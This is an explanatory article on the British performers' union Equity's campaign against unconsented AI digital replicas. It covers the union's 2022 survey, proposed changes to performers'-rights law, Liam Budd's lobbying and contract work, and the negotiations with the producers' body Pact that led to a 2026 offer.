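# Equity's Stop AI Stealing the Show Campaign and Liam Budd's Role in It

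## What Equity's 2022 report found and demanded

Stop AI Stealing the Show is a campaign by Equity, the British trade union for actors, voice artists and other performers. It aims to stop companies from using artificial intelligence (AI) to copy performers' voices, faces and performances without consent and pay. Equity launched the campaign in April 2022 with a report of the same name. Liam Budd, then a policy officer at the union, led the campaign and later worked on Equity's contracts as a union official.

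Equity has bargained for performers since 1930. Its report *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2022) put its membership at more than 47,000, including singers, dancers, models, stunt performers and stage managers. The Morning Star's *Equity urges members to vote to protect them from AI abuses* (2025) gave a figure of 50,000. The union gets much of its strength from collective agreements, which are contracts with employers, or their trade body, that set minimum pay and conditions. Paul Fleming, Equity's general secretary, told a House of Lords inquiry in October 2022 that producers make 95% of British film and television under such agreements. In the same evidence, published in the Communications and Digital Committee's *A creative future* (2022), he estimated that 80% to 90% of Equity's members earn less than £20,000 a year from the industry.

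Low pay helps explain why the union worried about unglamorous jobs. Fleming told the committee that radio jingles paid fairly well because the work was repetitive, and that the money supported members during badly paid theatre work. By 2022 software was already producing many of the jingles.

### How AI was entering performers' work

Equity's voice artists worried most about audiobooks. Publishers could automate narration with the technology behind Siri and Alexa. Equity cited a forecast by Bradley Metrock, chief executive of Digital Book World, that the best synthetic voices would reach human levels within 12 to 24 months.

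In screen work, companies were building digital avatars that could talk with users, and producers were scanning actors' bodies for visual effects. One member told Equity that a large production company had required a 3D body scan without explaining what it meant. The performer learned only after signing non-disclosure agreements that the company could reuse the scan outside the film. Lucasfilm recreated the dead actor Peter Cushing for *Rogue One* (2016), and Equity worked with his estate to make sure the company paid. Deepfakes, realistic forgeries of video or audio made with machine learning, were another concern. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, estimated that 96% of them were pornographic and depicted women.

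Equity called most of this "performance synthetisation". A plainer term is "digital replica", meaning an AI-made or computer-made copy of a real person's voice, face, body or way of moving.

ArtsProfessional dated the report's release to Thursday 21 April 2022. Four days later, BroadwayWorld ran the union's launch text under the headline *Equity Launches Campaign Against AI* (2022), which overstated the union's position. Equity wanted consent, payment and a change in the law, not a ban. It supported AI "used ethically and responsibly" and thought the technology could benefit its members by letting a performer appear in several productions over the same period and by opening more work to deaf and disabled members. "We are not utter Luddites on this," Fleming told the Lords. Variety reported that the union's backers included the actor Talulah Riley, the peer Lord Clement-Jones and the Canadian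 voice artist Bev Standing, who had sued TikTok over the use of her voice.

### The member survey

Equity's survey ran from 30 November 2021 to 4 January 2022 and received 430 responses. The table gives the main results, with percentages converted into approximate numbers of people.

| Finding | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen job listings involving AI | 36% of all respondents (61% of audio artists) | 155 |
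| Had done work involving AI | 18% of all respondents | 77 |
| Did not fully understand their performers' rights before signing | 79% of those who had done AI work | 61 |
| Saw AI as a threat to employment in the performing arts | 65% of all respondents (93% of audio artists) | 280 |
| Wanted new legal protection against AI reproduction without consent | 93% of all respondents | 400 |
| Wanted new laws to regulate deepfakes | 94% of all respondents | 404 |

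The most widely repeated figure in the launch coverage, 79%, comes from the smallest group of respondents. About 77 people, 18% of the 430 surveyed, had done AI work, and 79% of them is about 61 people. The numbers for each type of job are smaller still. Of those who had done AI work, 40% had done performance capture, 29% text-to-speech, and 24% each (about 18 people) voice replicas and avatars. *Actors Act Against AI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, presented some of these percentages as shares of all 430 respondents, which would make 24% more than 100 people instead of about 18.

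Respondents chose to take part, and a performer with a grievance about AI has more reason to respond than one who has never come across it. Even with a random sample of 77 performers with AI work, the 79% would carry a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The 430 respondents made up less than 1% of Equity's membership, but the launch text attributed the demand for new protections to "93% of Equity members", when the figure describes only those who answered. Equity did not publish how many audio artists responded, so the size of the group behind their 61% (job listings) and 93% (threat to employment) is unknown.

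A "full understanding" of a statute is also a demanding standard, and Equity published no comparable figure for ordinary acting contracts, so the answers about rights cannot show whether AI work confused performers more than other work did. A single survey cannot support the report's statement that unauthorised use was "increasingly common", because showing an increase requires at least two measurements.

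The survey is better evidence that certain practices existed than of how common they were. One respondent got a job as a foreign synthetic voice for a large technology company, but could not learn the company's name before signing a contract that gave away all rights. Another reported that an AI company had asked for 30 minutes of audio, in a range of narration styles, as an audition. A third had seen audiobook jobs advertised as in-house research, under contracts that gave the company the voice forever. Accounts like these show what a union should look for in a contract.

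A later survey of audiovisual performers by CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, is more useful for judging prevalence because it recorded performers' experiences, while Equity's headline figures mostly recorded understanding and opinion. The University of Glasgow's *Audiovisual performers under threat from AI and low earnings* says that 19% had received requests for images or audio to create a digital lookalike or soundalike, and 8% reported that someone had made one without their consent. These figures suggest the problem affected a minority of performers, though not a negligible one.

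### The gap in performers' rights

Equity's legal argument concerns performers' rights, which let a performer control the recording of a performance and the copying of that recording. Under section 182(1) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, a person infringes those rights by recording all or a substantial part of a performance directly from the live event without consent. Section 182A applies the same rule to copying a recording, including making temporary or indirect copies. Neither section gives the performer control over the performance itself.

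The union took its analysis of this gap from Mathilde Pavis, a legal scholar at the University of Exeter. Pavis (2020) had presented it to the Intellectual Property Office, the government body that handles copyright policy, in *Artificial intelligence and performers' rights*. She argued that an AI system resembles an actor who imitates Margaret Thatcher's voice and manner. The Act controls the copying of a film of a Thatcher speech, but it does not apply to the actor's imitation because the actor does not copy a recording.

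The argument depends on how the software works. In Pavis's account, a system first detects the features that make Thatcher recognisable in existing footage, and the movements and speech of a second performer who will "drive" the replica. It then reduces both to simplified representations and generates new sound and images that combine Thatcher's likeness with the other performer's delivery. A final step may blend the result into a film. The replica says things Thatcher never said, and it need not contain any of the original footage.

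Pavis considered the law unsettled. A replica is usually a film or sound recording, so a court could read "recording" literally and apply section 182(1) to it. But the court would then have to treat footage of an event that never happened as a recording made "directly from the live performance". Section 182A could cover replicas more easily because it includes indirect copies. Pavis still advised against stretching either section. Parliament gave authors a right to control the copying of their works but gave performers a narrower right over recordings, and Pavis thought the difference was deliberate.

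Equity's report omits a qualification in Pavis's submission. A developer who copies recordings of a performer while gathering data for a replica probably already infringes performers' rights, whatever the legal status of the finished replica. Pavis set the point aside because a system can, in principle, extract what it needs without making such copies. It could still matter a good deal to a performer with a complaint, because a claim about the copying would not require a court to classify the replica.

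Equity endorsed Pavis's proposed amendments:

- Section 182(1) would treat making a replica from a live performance as an act of recording.
- Section 182A would treat making a replica from a recording as an act of copying.
- Alternatively, Parliament would create a separate right to control the reproduction of a performance.

Equity presented the separate right as a fallback, but Pavis's detailed analysis recommended it over the other two changes as the clearer solution. It would also be the larger change. Human and AI imitation fall outside the current Act for the same reason, so a broadly worded right over "reproduction" could cover impressionists as well as software. Pavis proposed keeping the existing exceptions to performers' rights and called for research on whether new ones were needed.

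Daniel Guthrie, director general of the Alliance for Intellectual Property, argued that April that it was "too soon to make major changes" because copyright law was flexible and AI was still emerging, ArtsProfessional reported. Elena Cooper, a copyright historian at Glasgow, agreed with Equity that there was a gap in the law in an interview with Theo Bosanquet for The Stage. The government has since moved towards the union's view on that point. Its 2026 report on AI and copyright identified existing copyright and performers' rights as inadequate for digital replicas, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary.

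### Demands and commitments

The report made six demands of the government:

- amend the 1988 Act to protect performers against AI-made replicas;
- amend it again to introduce image rights, with a register similar to Guernsey's;
- implement the Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances urgently;
- take forward the parts of the EU Copyright Directive that help creators obtain fair returns from new media services;
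- make stronger rights for creators a key part of the National AI Strategy, the ten-year plan that ministers had published in September 2021;
- research the effects of AI on the entertainment industry and on performers' rights.

The Beijing Treaty, finalised in 2012, grants economic and moral rights in audiovisual performances. Moral rights protect a performer's non-economic interests, such as being named and objecting to distortion of a performance. In the UK they cover only the sound of a performance, and a performer must assert the right to be named, so Equity had been encouraging agents to add a clause asserting it to contracts. Ratification would fill a gap in UK law, but the treaty's protections apply to performances recorded on film or in another audiovisual medium. They would probably help most against a deepfake that alters genuine footage and least against a replica that software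 generates from scratch.

The UK has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Ministers were still "considering options" in May 2025, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Performing Arts* (2025). When a peer asked again in March 2026, Baroness Twycross replied that the government keeps legal frameworks under review (Parallel Parliament, *Performing Arts*, 2026).

Image rights would go further, because they protect the person rather than a particular performance. Equity also called them personality rights and made a fuller proposal for them in 2026. English courts offer only partial substitutes. Cooper pointed to the racing driver Eddie Irvine, who won damages over a doctored photograph in a radio station's advertising, and to the singer Rihanna, who won against Topshop over T-shirts bearing her picture. Both succeeded because the public might have believed they had endorsed the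 product, but a replica in a drama may not imply any endorsement.

Guernsey's law instead lets people register an image right as property that they can license or sell. Equity wanted a similar register for the UK, with protection that continued after death. Its own account of Guernsey gives some reason for caution, because most registrants were image rights companies on the island or people looking for new ways to protect a persona. Equity did not explain what registration would cost or whether unregistered performers would have any protection, though these details would decide which of its low-paid members benefited.

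The EU directive addresses the problem of creators who sign away their rights and then lose track of the money. It requires companies to report how they use a work and what it earns, lets creators claim more if their original pay was disproportionately low, and allows them to take rights back if nobody exploits the work. The UK supported the directive as a member state but declined to implement it after Brexit. On the AI strategy, Equity complained that two government consultations on AI and intellectual property had asked no specific questions about strengthening performers' rights. Lord Clement-Jones made a similar case at the launch, where Kelly, in *Jobs at Risk as AI Takes Hold in Entertainment Industry*, quoted him calling for performers' rights to be at "the very heart" of the strategy.

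Equity also made four commitments to its members. It would negotiate new collective agreements with AI companies. It would add terms on digital replicas to its existing film, television and radio agreements, so that any use beyond the agreed one required consent and payment. It would seek the same system for historic performances, including those of members who had died, and it would provide educational tools for members facing AI contracts. The union had a recent precedent in the related field of video games, where it had agreed minimum fees and conditions with the voice studio OMUK in December 2021.

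### Can performers make contracts without new rights?

Those commitments are hard to reconcile with one of the report's legal claims. Equity wrote that without new rights, performers are "unable to form contracts" to authorise replicas of their performance or likeness. That wording, which comes from Pavis, is too strong. Even without a statutory right in the replica, a voice artist and a company can agree that the company may build one and use it for one named purpose, and must pay again for any other. Some of Equity's survey respondents had received contracts of this general kind, on terms they disliked. Fleming himself told the Lords that producers who re-animated actors for "Star Wars" had done so under British collective agreements, with proper results.

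But a contract binds only the people who make it. Bev Standing told Variety that she had recorded her voice in 2018 for a translation app, and that TikTok used the recordings two years later for its text-to-speech feature. She had no agreement with TikTok to enforce, but she sued, claiming that she owned the copyright in her voice files, and the company settled. A performer whose employer owned the recordings, or whose voice someone had cloned from a broadcast, might have had a much weaker claim.

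A statutory right would apply even to companies that had never dealt with the performer. It would also strengthen the performer's position in negotiations, since a company that can lawfully make a replica without permission has little reason to pay for permission. Elsewhere in the submission, Pavis wrote of "secure contracts", which is the more defensible version of the claim.

It also fits what Fleming asked of the Communications and Digital Committee. He wanted legal backing for the agreements that Equity negotiates, especially in newer industries such as video games, where the union had only one agreement and he doubted that producers would negotiate without the threat of legislation. He did not want a statutory royalty system, which he thought would serve members worse than bargaining.

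## Liam Budd's public case and his work on contracts

Budd worked on both parts of the position that Fleming put to the Lords. He lobbied for stronger legal rights as a policy officer. He also dealt with the contracts that companies were already offering, in his role as an industrial official, a job that includes negotiating and enforcing the union's agreements.

Before joining Equity, Budd was a policy manager at the Incorporated Society of Musicians and a political adviser for the Labour Party, according to a University of Reading profile. By June 2023 he had moved from policy to become industrial official for new media, which some sources call "audio and new media". By December 2024 he was industrial official for recorded media. The undated Reading profile places him in the same department. It is unclear whether he still holds the post in late 2026.

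Fleming appears to have become the union's main public voice on AI by 2026, though he had spoken for it on AI from the start. In 2023 he appeared before the Commons science committee, according to Movieguide's *Why the U.K. Entertainment Industry is Calling for A.I. Regulation*. In 2026 Equity declared that it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections", according to Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries*.

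### Lobbying Parliament

In June 2022 Budd, speaking as Equity's policy officer, told the technology news site UKTN that the government's National AI Strategy had left performers out. He repeated the report's demands about the strategy and copyright law, and its support for ethical uses of AI. He objected to companies replacing skilled performers with AI because it seemed cheaper and more convenient.

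The campaign had by then won some support in Parliament. On 25 May 2022 Claire Hanna, an MP from Northern Ireland's Social Democratic and Labour Party, tabled an early day motion, which lets MPs record an opinion but rarely leads to a debate. The motion endorsed the campaign's demands on the National AI Strategy and the 1988 Act. Twelve MPs had signed by the time of Budd's interview. The UK Parliament (2022) record lists 26 signatures, the last from October 2023. Members of seven parties and several independents signed, but no Conservative did. The Conservatives were in government, so ministers had little reason to act on the motion.

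Ministers also rejected the campaign's premise. When a peer asked about Equity's report in 2022, the government replied that the UK's framework included "strong protections for performers' rights", according to Parallel Parliament. It later told Parliament that the Act let performers control reproductions of their performances whatever technology a company used. The law firm Lewis Silkin called that answer "something of a red herring", since software can generate a new performance without copying the original.

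### Which jobs were at risk

Budd told The Stage that the voice jobs most exposed to AI were e-learning narration, automated phone menus and call-waiting messages, which can make up a large part of a voice artist's income. ArtsProfessional reported that he also called the quality of AI contracts "a huge problem" because companies often asked performers to sign away their rights forever without explaining where they would use the work.

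Budd developed the argument in a 2023 article for The Buzz, writing that voice artists often received a single payment for a voice that a company might use forever, on thousands of projects. Others, he wrote, were finding that companies had used their voices without permission. He also wrote that AI could not replace human creative expression but was starting to replace jobs. Both can be true if employers will accept a worse performance at a lower price, which is plausible for a phone menu but less so for a leading role in a drama. Budd made the union's case to voice artists again that year on the podcast The Last Human Voice, in an episode about how unions were helping performers whom AI might replace.

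Budd's 2022 interview included a forecast, similar to the one in Equity's report, that the best synthetic voices would reach human levels within one to two years. That period ended in mid-2024. That December, Nick Lynes, co-chief executive of the film software company Flawless, told MPs that synthetic audio was "not there" for the full range of performance. This was his professional opinion, not a listening-test result, and it is now two years old. He was also applying a higher standard than many employers would, because a synthetic voice can fall well short of an actor's range and still be good enough for a training course. The jobs that worried Budd most were therefore at risk whether or not the forecast came true.

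### The 2023 toolkit and its model contract

On 8 June 2023 Equity published an AI toolkit, which it had produced with Mathilde Pavis after a large increase in members asking for help. It had four parts, listed by British Theatre Guide:

- a vision statement on the ethical use of AI in entertainment;
- a template contract for "performance cloning", Equity's term at the time for making a digital replica;
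- model AI clauses, for performers to add to other contracts;
- a template notice demanding that a platform take down infringing material.

Coverage of the launch described the template contract's purpose but not its terms on duration, fees or termination. The advice that Equity and others gave performers still shows how such a contract should work. Suppose a company wants to build a synthetic voice from a narrator's recordings and use it in online training courses.

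The narrator needs to know what the company will record and who will end up with the result. Brava's guidance for voice artists, which quotes Pavis, suggests asking which recordings will train the system and whether they will be new or existing ones. Equity told performers to be wary of unusual requests, such as recording over the phone. ArtsProfessional reported that Equity also knew of artists who had recorded their voices "for research" with major AI voice developers and then found that they had assigned their rights to a client. The client could use the voice, or a synthetic copy of it, commercially.

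The contract should then list the permitted uses. Equity advised performers to establish the scope of the work and where it would appear, such as on a website, in an app or on social media. If the narrator agrees only to training courses, the company needs new permission to use the voice in an advertisement and should pay again.

Equity could offer less help with the size of the fee. Budd wrote in The Buzz that the union had no set rates for AI voice work, although members could ask for guidance on an offer. He objected to one-off payments. To use invented figures, a £1,000 fee for a voice that appears in 1,000 projects works out at £1 a project. A right to further pay for uses beyond the agreed scope helps only if the scope is narrow. If the contract covers "all company products", the company may never owe the performer anything more.

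Budd's complaint about perpetual rights implies that the contract should have an end date. Brava also asks who owns the voice model, how long the company will store it and whether anyone can remove it when the project is over. At that point the model matters more than the recordings, because a company that deletes the recordings but keeps the model can still produce new speech in the narrator's voice.

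If the voice appears somewhere else, the narrator can send the takedown notice. But the notice is a claim of intellectual property infringement, and the gap in the 1988 Act makes that hard to prove when the software has copied no recording. Lewis Silkin suggested data protection law as another route, since it gives people a right to have their data erased.

*How the UK's performers union is protecting actors against AI* (Walfisz, 2023) quotes Pavis, who had helped write the toolkit, describing it as a "very good, but temporary" solution until the government reformed the law. Budd likewise asked the government to "step in with robust measures". A template contract is limited because each performer has to persuade a company to accept it, and the company can instead hire someone who does not ask. Producers who sign a collective agreement, however, must offer its terms to everyone it covers.

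Budd also wanted collective agreements with AI companies, but the makers of AI-generated content, unlike film and television producers, had no trade body for Equity to negotiate with. "It's all very fragmented," he said in UKTN's *UK arts union ‘ready’ to strike if AI agreements aren’t reached* (2024). Equity had held introductory talks with ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, and with similar firms. In the same interview, Budd criticised the government's "wait and see approach" and said the union was ready for industrial action as it sought AI terms in film and television.

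### Budd's evidence to MPs

On 11 December 2024 Budd gave evidence to the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee for its inquiry into British film and high-end television. He appeared with Pavis and Ed Newton-Rex, chief executive of Fairly Trained and organiser of a statement against unlicensed AI training. The transcript is in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2024).

Budd asked the MPs to consider performers separately from copyright owners. An actor normally licenses or assigns rights to a producer, who then owns the copyright in the film. Both lose if an AI company trains on the film without permission, but the actor's face and voice are also in the data. He said performers were competing with systems trained on their own work, and that audio artists and supporting artists (extras) were the worst affected. Lost licensing income hurt them badly because many relied on secondary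 payments. Budd gave no figures for lost work or income.

His main requests concerned the law:

- **AI training:** The government was about to consult on copyright and AI. Budd wanted it to "absolutely abandon" any system that let companies train on creative work unless the owner opted out, and to ask specific questions about performers' rights.
- **Old contracts:** He wanted legal certainty that companies could not treat contracts signed years ago as permission for AI training or data scraping.
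- **Moral rights:** The government should implement the Beijing Treaty and make the resulting rights unwaivable, so that producers could not remove them through a standard contract clause.
- **Data protection:** He wanted clear enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and an explanation of how it relates to intellectual property.
- **Image rights:** He suggested Guernsey's register as "inspiration".

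Guernsey was an awkward example because its image rights can be sold. Moments earlier, Pavis had advised the committee not to make any new likeness right transferable, because media companies and platforms would acquire it from the people it was meant to protect. A performer with little bargaining power could lose a Guernsey image right in the same kind of contract that Budd was complaining about.

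Budd said film and television already had collective bargaining, so unions and producers could settle many questions themselves. They had been discussing AI terms for six months, and he hoped for a new framework in the new year. Equity did not announce those protections until November 2026 (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*). Budd was more concerned about audio and video games, which he said had no collectively bargained agreements. This was slightly overstated, since Equity had made a deal with OMUK in 2021, but most of the work did fall outside any agreement. He asked for a separate parliamentary inquiry into video games.

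### What AI companies and producers said

Before it heard from Budd, the committee questioned three people who used or sold AI in film and television. All three supported consent but disagreed about whether legislation was needed.

Lynes thought it "dangerous" to legislate too quickly for a fast-changing technology. He argued that distributors were already cautious because they did not know how courts would apply copyright law to AI, and that unions were strong enough to influence how companies behaved. Flawless had built consent into its software. An actor could watch an altered line of dialogue in an app and approve it or record another version.

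Benjamin Field, executive producer at Deep Fusion Films, wanted legislation to support standards that the industry had spent 18 months to two years agreeing. His company had made *Virtually Parkinson*, which used an AI version of the late broadcaster Michael Parkinson's voice. Field had licensed the voice, but he told the MPs that nothing obliged another producer to do the same. He also wanted legal standards because he expected foreign buyers to trust British programmes made under them. One American network had already agreed to a development deal because of the British industry's guidelines, which suggests that standards had some value without a statute.

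Martin Adams, co-founder of the visual effects company Metaphysic, wanted firm legislation on ordinary people's personal data. Companies could use these people's faces and voices as they already used those of film stars. For film and television, he preferred more specific rules. He thought it reasonable to pay actors for digital work as if they had attended a reshoot, an approach he credited to SAG-AFTRA's agreement in the United States.

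Lynes's argument is most convincing for the large productions he works with. A distributor worried about a lawsuit and a union with a collective agreement can both restrain a studio. But the distributor's caution depends on legal uncertainty, which will end when courts or Parliament settle the question, possibly in favour of AI companies. Neither restraint does much to protect a narrator dealing alone with a voice-cloning firm. Similarly, Field said that people who make videos at home with AI tools would "absolutely" not follow the industry's guidelines. Budd's case for legislation is therefore stronger outside film and television, even though the inquiry was about those industries.

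### What the committee recommended

The Culture, Media and Sport Committee published *British film and high-end television* on 10 April 2025. In its chapter *Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, the committee accepted much of what Budd had asked for.

| Budd's request | The committee's response |
|---|---|
| Abandon an opt-out system for AI training | Drop the opt-out proposal and require developers to license copyrighted works |
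| Legal certainty about old contracts | Legislate so that nobody can interpret old waivers as permission for AI tools to use recorded performances |
| Beijing Treaty, with unwaivable moral rights | Implement it within six months, with unwaivable rights |
| Enforcement of GDPR and clarity about its relation to intellectual property | Review GDPR and the 1988 Act within six months to see whether new legislation is needed |
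| Image rights, perhaps on Guernsey's model | Discussed, but no specific recommendation |
| An inquiry into video games | No recommendation in the AI chapter |

The committee was more cautious about new rights than about existing ones. It described Equity's proposed amendments to the 1988 Act and agreed that current legislation was failing performers, but recommended a review instead of endorsing the amendments. It also repeated the union's 79% figure without mentioning how few performers that figure covered.

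Field's influence is visible in another proposal, on certification. He had told the MPs about early discussions with BAFTA, the British film and television academy, on a certification scheme for ethical AI. The committee wanted the government to make certification compulsory for UK-based broadcasters and for productions that claim tax incentives or National Lottery funding. This would give producers a financial reason to respect consent without creating a new right for performers. It would not apply to an audiobook publisher or a voice-cloning company that received no such funding.

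The Culture, Media and Sport Committee published the government's response on 3 July 2025. The law firm Reed Smith judged in *UK government responds to report on British film and high-end TV* that ministers had largely dismissed or deferred the main proposals. The UK did not ratify the Beijing Treaty by the committee's six-month deadline, which passed in October 2025.

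## The dispute with film and television producers over AI terms

Budd had told MPs that unions and producers could settle many AI questions in film and television by bargaining. Equity began talks with Pact, the UK producers' trade body, in mid-2024 but had no offer to put to its members until November 2026.

### What the agreements cover and what Equity claimed

Equity has separate agreements with Pact for television and cinema, according to Pact's *Engaging in Collective Agreements & HR Issues*. The 2019 television agreement covers actors, dancers and stunt performers in programmes for broadcast or subscription streaming. The 2021 film agreement covers features with a cinema release and also includes voiceover artists and children. Extras have a separate agreement.

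The terms affect large American companies as well as British independents, because they set the minimum for contracts with streamers such as Apple, Netflix and Disney+. Fleming said in December 2025 that producers make 90% of British film and television under these agreements. An AI clause in them would therefore cover many more performers than the 2023 model contract.

Neither agreement had any AI terms. In Televisual's *Actors call on Pact for AI protections*, the actor Tamsin Greig called it "completely untenable" to have "no explicit protections in our contracts". Data protection law and performers' rights still applied, but no clause in the agreements limited what a producer could do with an actor's body scan.

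Equity wanted terms based on explicit consent, transparency and fair pay, according to C21Media's *UK performers prepared to take industrial action over AI in landslide vote*. It wanted these terms for both digital replicas and AI training, which uses recordings or other data, often from many people, to build a model. The model may generate performances that resemble no one in the data, so a performer may never find out that a company used their work.

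Equity argued that producers, content owners and third parties should all need a performer's informed consent for AI training, Screen Daily reported. This was a much bigger request than consent for replicas. A replica of one actor requires only that actor's consent, but a producer who wants to license a whole film to an AI company might need consent from everyone in the cast, and a single refusal could hold up the deal or force the company to cut scenes. Producers could earn money from such licences, so they had a financial reason to resist.

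### The open letter

By June 2025 Equity had been waiting more than a year for a formal counterproposal on AI. The union organised an open letter before a meeting with Pact on 25 June. When Televisual reported on the letter, 1,472 people had signed it, including Greig, Alan Davies, Emma D'Arcy and Nicola Walker.

The signatories called AI training "a red line in these negotiations". They said they would not accept any deal without key protections for the use of their personal data to train AI systems and create AI-generated performances.

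They alleged that producers had scanned thousands of performers on set without informed consent, but gave no source for the number. Pact disputed this account, telling Screen Daily that most productions do not scan their cast, that effects-heavy productions had done so for many years, and that producers tell performers when and why they are being scanned, usually for editing.

Both accounts could be largely true. A small proportion of productions could scan thousands of people over several years, and an actor who is told that a scan is for editing has not necessarily given informed consent to everything a company might later do with it. But Pact's claim that performers know why they are being scanned does not match the account of the scanned member in Equity's 2022 report.

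### The vote on refusing scans

Equity then held an indicative (non-binding) ballot asking members whether they were prepared to refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. The ballot closed on 18 December 2025, and Fleming announced the result the same day.

InPublishing reported that 7,732 members were eligible to vote, all of them actors, stunt performers or dancers who had worked under a Pact agreement since 2021. Turnout was 75.1%, or about 5,800 people, and 99.6% of them said they were prepared to refuse. Screen Daily put the number of eligible members at 7,746.

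This vote is far stronger evidence of members' views than the 2022 survey. Even if everyone who did not vote was opposed, about three-quarters of eligible members were willing to refuse to be scanned. Eligible members made up only about a sixth of Equity's membership, but they were the people the agreements covered.

British law protects union members who take industrial action only if their union has first won a statutory ballot, which must follow detailed legal rules. The December vote was not a statutory ballot, so an actor who relied on it to refuse a contractually required scan would have had no such protection. Equity said it would hold a statutory ballot if Pact did not agree to the protections it wanted.

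It is also unclear how much disruption a refusal would have caused. If Pact was right that most productions do not scan their cast, most could have carried on. The action would have affected effects-heavy films and series, which tend to have large budgets and expensive delays. Fleming thought members were ready to "significantly disrupt production". But refusing a scan does not stop a company from building a replica from existing footage, so the threat will probably become less effective as that technique improves.

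### Why the two sides disagreed

According to Sky News's *Actors vote for strike action over AI concerns* (2025), Equity reported significant progress on replicas and on synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that do not copy a particular person. By the time of the vote, replicas were no longer the main obstacle, but the use of recorded performances and scans for AI training was still unresolved.

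Two weeks before the result, Rumney (2025) told Pact's members in *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI* that the negotiations had been "constructive" overall. Pact said publicly that it had already offered AI terms consistent with those in other countries. It described Equity's further demands as "future-facing protections" that went beyond established safeguards, and argued that such terms were hard to agree while the technology's future was so uncertain. It offered to keep talking as things developed.

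Fleming wanted terms that would "build on, not merely replicate" what SAG-AFTRA had won after its 2023 strike. He had a reasonable answer to Pact's argument about uncertainty, since the 2019 and 2021 agreements showed how long terms can stay in place while technology changes. Waiting is also riskier for performers, who may have no practical way of getting their work out of a model once it has been used, whereas a producer who agrees to a badly drafted clause can renegotiate it a few years later.

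Pact made an improved offer in January 2026, meeting a deadline. Equity welcomed new wording on AI, and Fleming credited members' "determination to secure AI protections", the Morning Star reported. The dispute continued, with further talks on AI, pay, royalties and self-tapes, which are auditions that actors record themselves. The timing supports Fleming's claim that the ballot helped, although Pact had been negotiating on AI before the vote and might have improved its offer anyway.

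### New terms in the United States and Wales

Equity gained a new standard to bargain with on 4 June 2026, when SAG-AFTRA members ratified a four-year contract with the Hollywood studios and streamers. SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026) magazine reported that 91.42% of returned ballots were in favour. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reported turnout of only about 19%, so about 17% of eligible members voted for the deal.

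According to Wiggin, the contract added explicit protections for "no-scan" replicas, which producers make without scanning the performer, and required producers to get consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language. Producers also had to protect replicas from unauthorised access, use and copying. Dalton reported that a synthetic performer had to bring "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital capture of one.

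The Canary (2026) reported that Equity called this a "clear global minimum standard" and urged Pact and the streamers to propose a package that met it. The union listed the standard's main subjects as scanning, consent, data security, pay and a commitment to favour human performances. The list did not include AI training, which Equity's members had called a red line.

American unions had also found AI training difficult to negotiate. Screenwriters ratified their own four-year contract in April. The studios agreed to notify the writers' union when they licensed scripts for AI training, but not to pay the writers, according to RedShark News (2026). Some critics of the SAG-AFTRA contract also thought its four-year term was too long when AI was changing so quickly.

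On 8 June, four days after the SAG-AFTRA vote, Equity members approved a smaller agreement covering programmes commissioned by S4C, the Welsh-language broadcaster. The union had negotiated it with Teledwyr Annibynnol Cymru, the trade body for independent television producers in Wales. Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI* reported a 100% vote in favour but did not give the number of voters. The agreement runs until 31 December 2027.

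Under the S4C terms, nobody may digitally recreate, reuse or exploit a performer's voice, likeness or performance without prior informed consent and appropriate contractual safeguards. "Reuse" and "exploit" are broad words, so a performer could argue that they include feeding a recording into a training system, although a producer could reply that the clause is about replicas and other recognisable uses. The agreement also casts doubt on Equity's later claim, in C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026), that the Pact terms were the "first ever" collective AI protections in UK film and television. Equity had announced the S4C protections five months earlier.

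### The November 2026 offer

Equity opened a vote on Pact's final offer on 16 November 2026. Almost 8,000 members could take part. If they accepted, the agreement would run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

Equity's public summary confirmed that the offer protected performers' digital likenesses but did not give the detailed rules. Those come from a Guardian report, which EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) summarised:

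- **Consent:** A producer must get the performer's permission to use a replica in each project.
- **Payment:** The performer receives payment when a producer uses the replica.
- **Access:** Producers must limit access to people with a legitimate business need.
- **Strikes:** Producers may not use a replica during a strike if that use requires the performer's consent.

Consent for each project is probably the most valuable of these. It prevents a producer from treating an actor's signature on a first contract as consent for every sequel and spin-off, the kind of open-ended permission Budd had complained about in voice work. The strike rule protects the union as well as the individual, because a replica that could finish an actor's scenes would make a strike much less effective. But the rule only covers uses that require consent, so if a producer can use a replica for routine editing without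 asking, that work could continue during a strike.

The table compares the reported terms with those of the SAG-AFTRA contract.

| Subject | SAG-AFTRA contract, June 2026 | Pact offer, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas made without a scan | Explicit protection | No specific term reported |
| Consent | Includes consent for dubbing with a replica | Required for each project; no specific dubbing term reported |
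| Security | Protection from unauthorised access, use and copying | Access only for a legitimate business need |
| Synthetic performers | Must bring "significant additional value" | Safeguards to "prioritise human creativity"; no specific test reported |
| Length | Four years | Three years |

The offer seems to meet the American standard on some points, but the reports are too brief to show whether it does on all of them. Terms missing from the right-hand column may be in the agreement but unreported.

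Equity told members that the offer did not explicitly protect performances from being used to train AI systems, EconoTimes reported, citing the Guardian. The reported terms also don't require replicas to be deleted, though the full agreement might. Extras, whom Budd had named among the worst-affected performers, would not benefit directly because the offer covers featured artists and stunt performers.

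### How the terms would affect a scanned actor

Suppose members have accepted the offer, and a £60 million film shooting in 2027 needs to scan a supporting actor for a scene in which the character falls from a building. Bertie Carvel, an actor on Equity's screen and new media committee, described the process to Sky News. The performer stands in a studio or mobile pod surrounded by hundreds of cameras, which take thousands of images within seconds. Technicians can then build a 3D model from them.

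The producer asks for permission to use the replica in this film and pays for that use. The visual effects team can open the files because it needs them for its work. An employee who is just curious, or a different production that wants a face for a crowd scene, should not have access.

Two years later the producer wants to use the replica in a sequel. The first permission does not cover the new film, so the producer has to ask and pay again. The actor can refuse or ask for a higher fee. If the actors are on strike at the time, the producer cannot use the replica for any work that needs the actor's consent.

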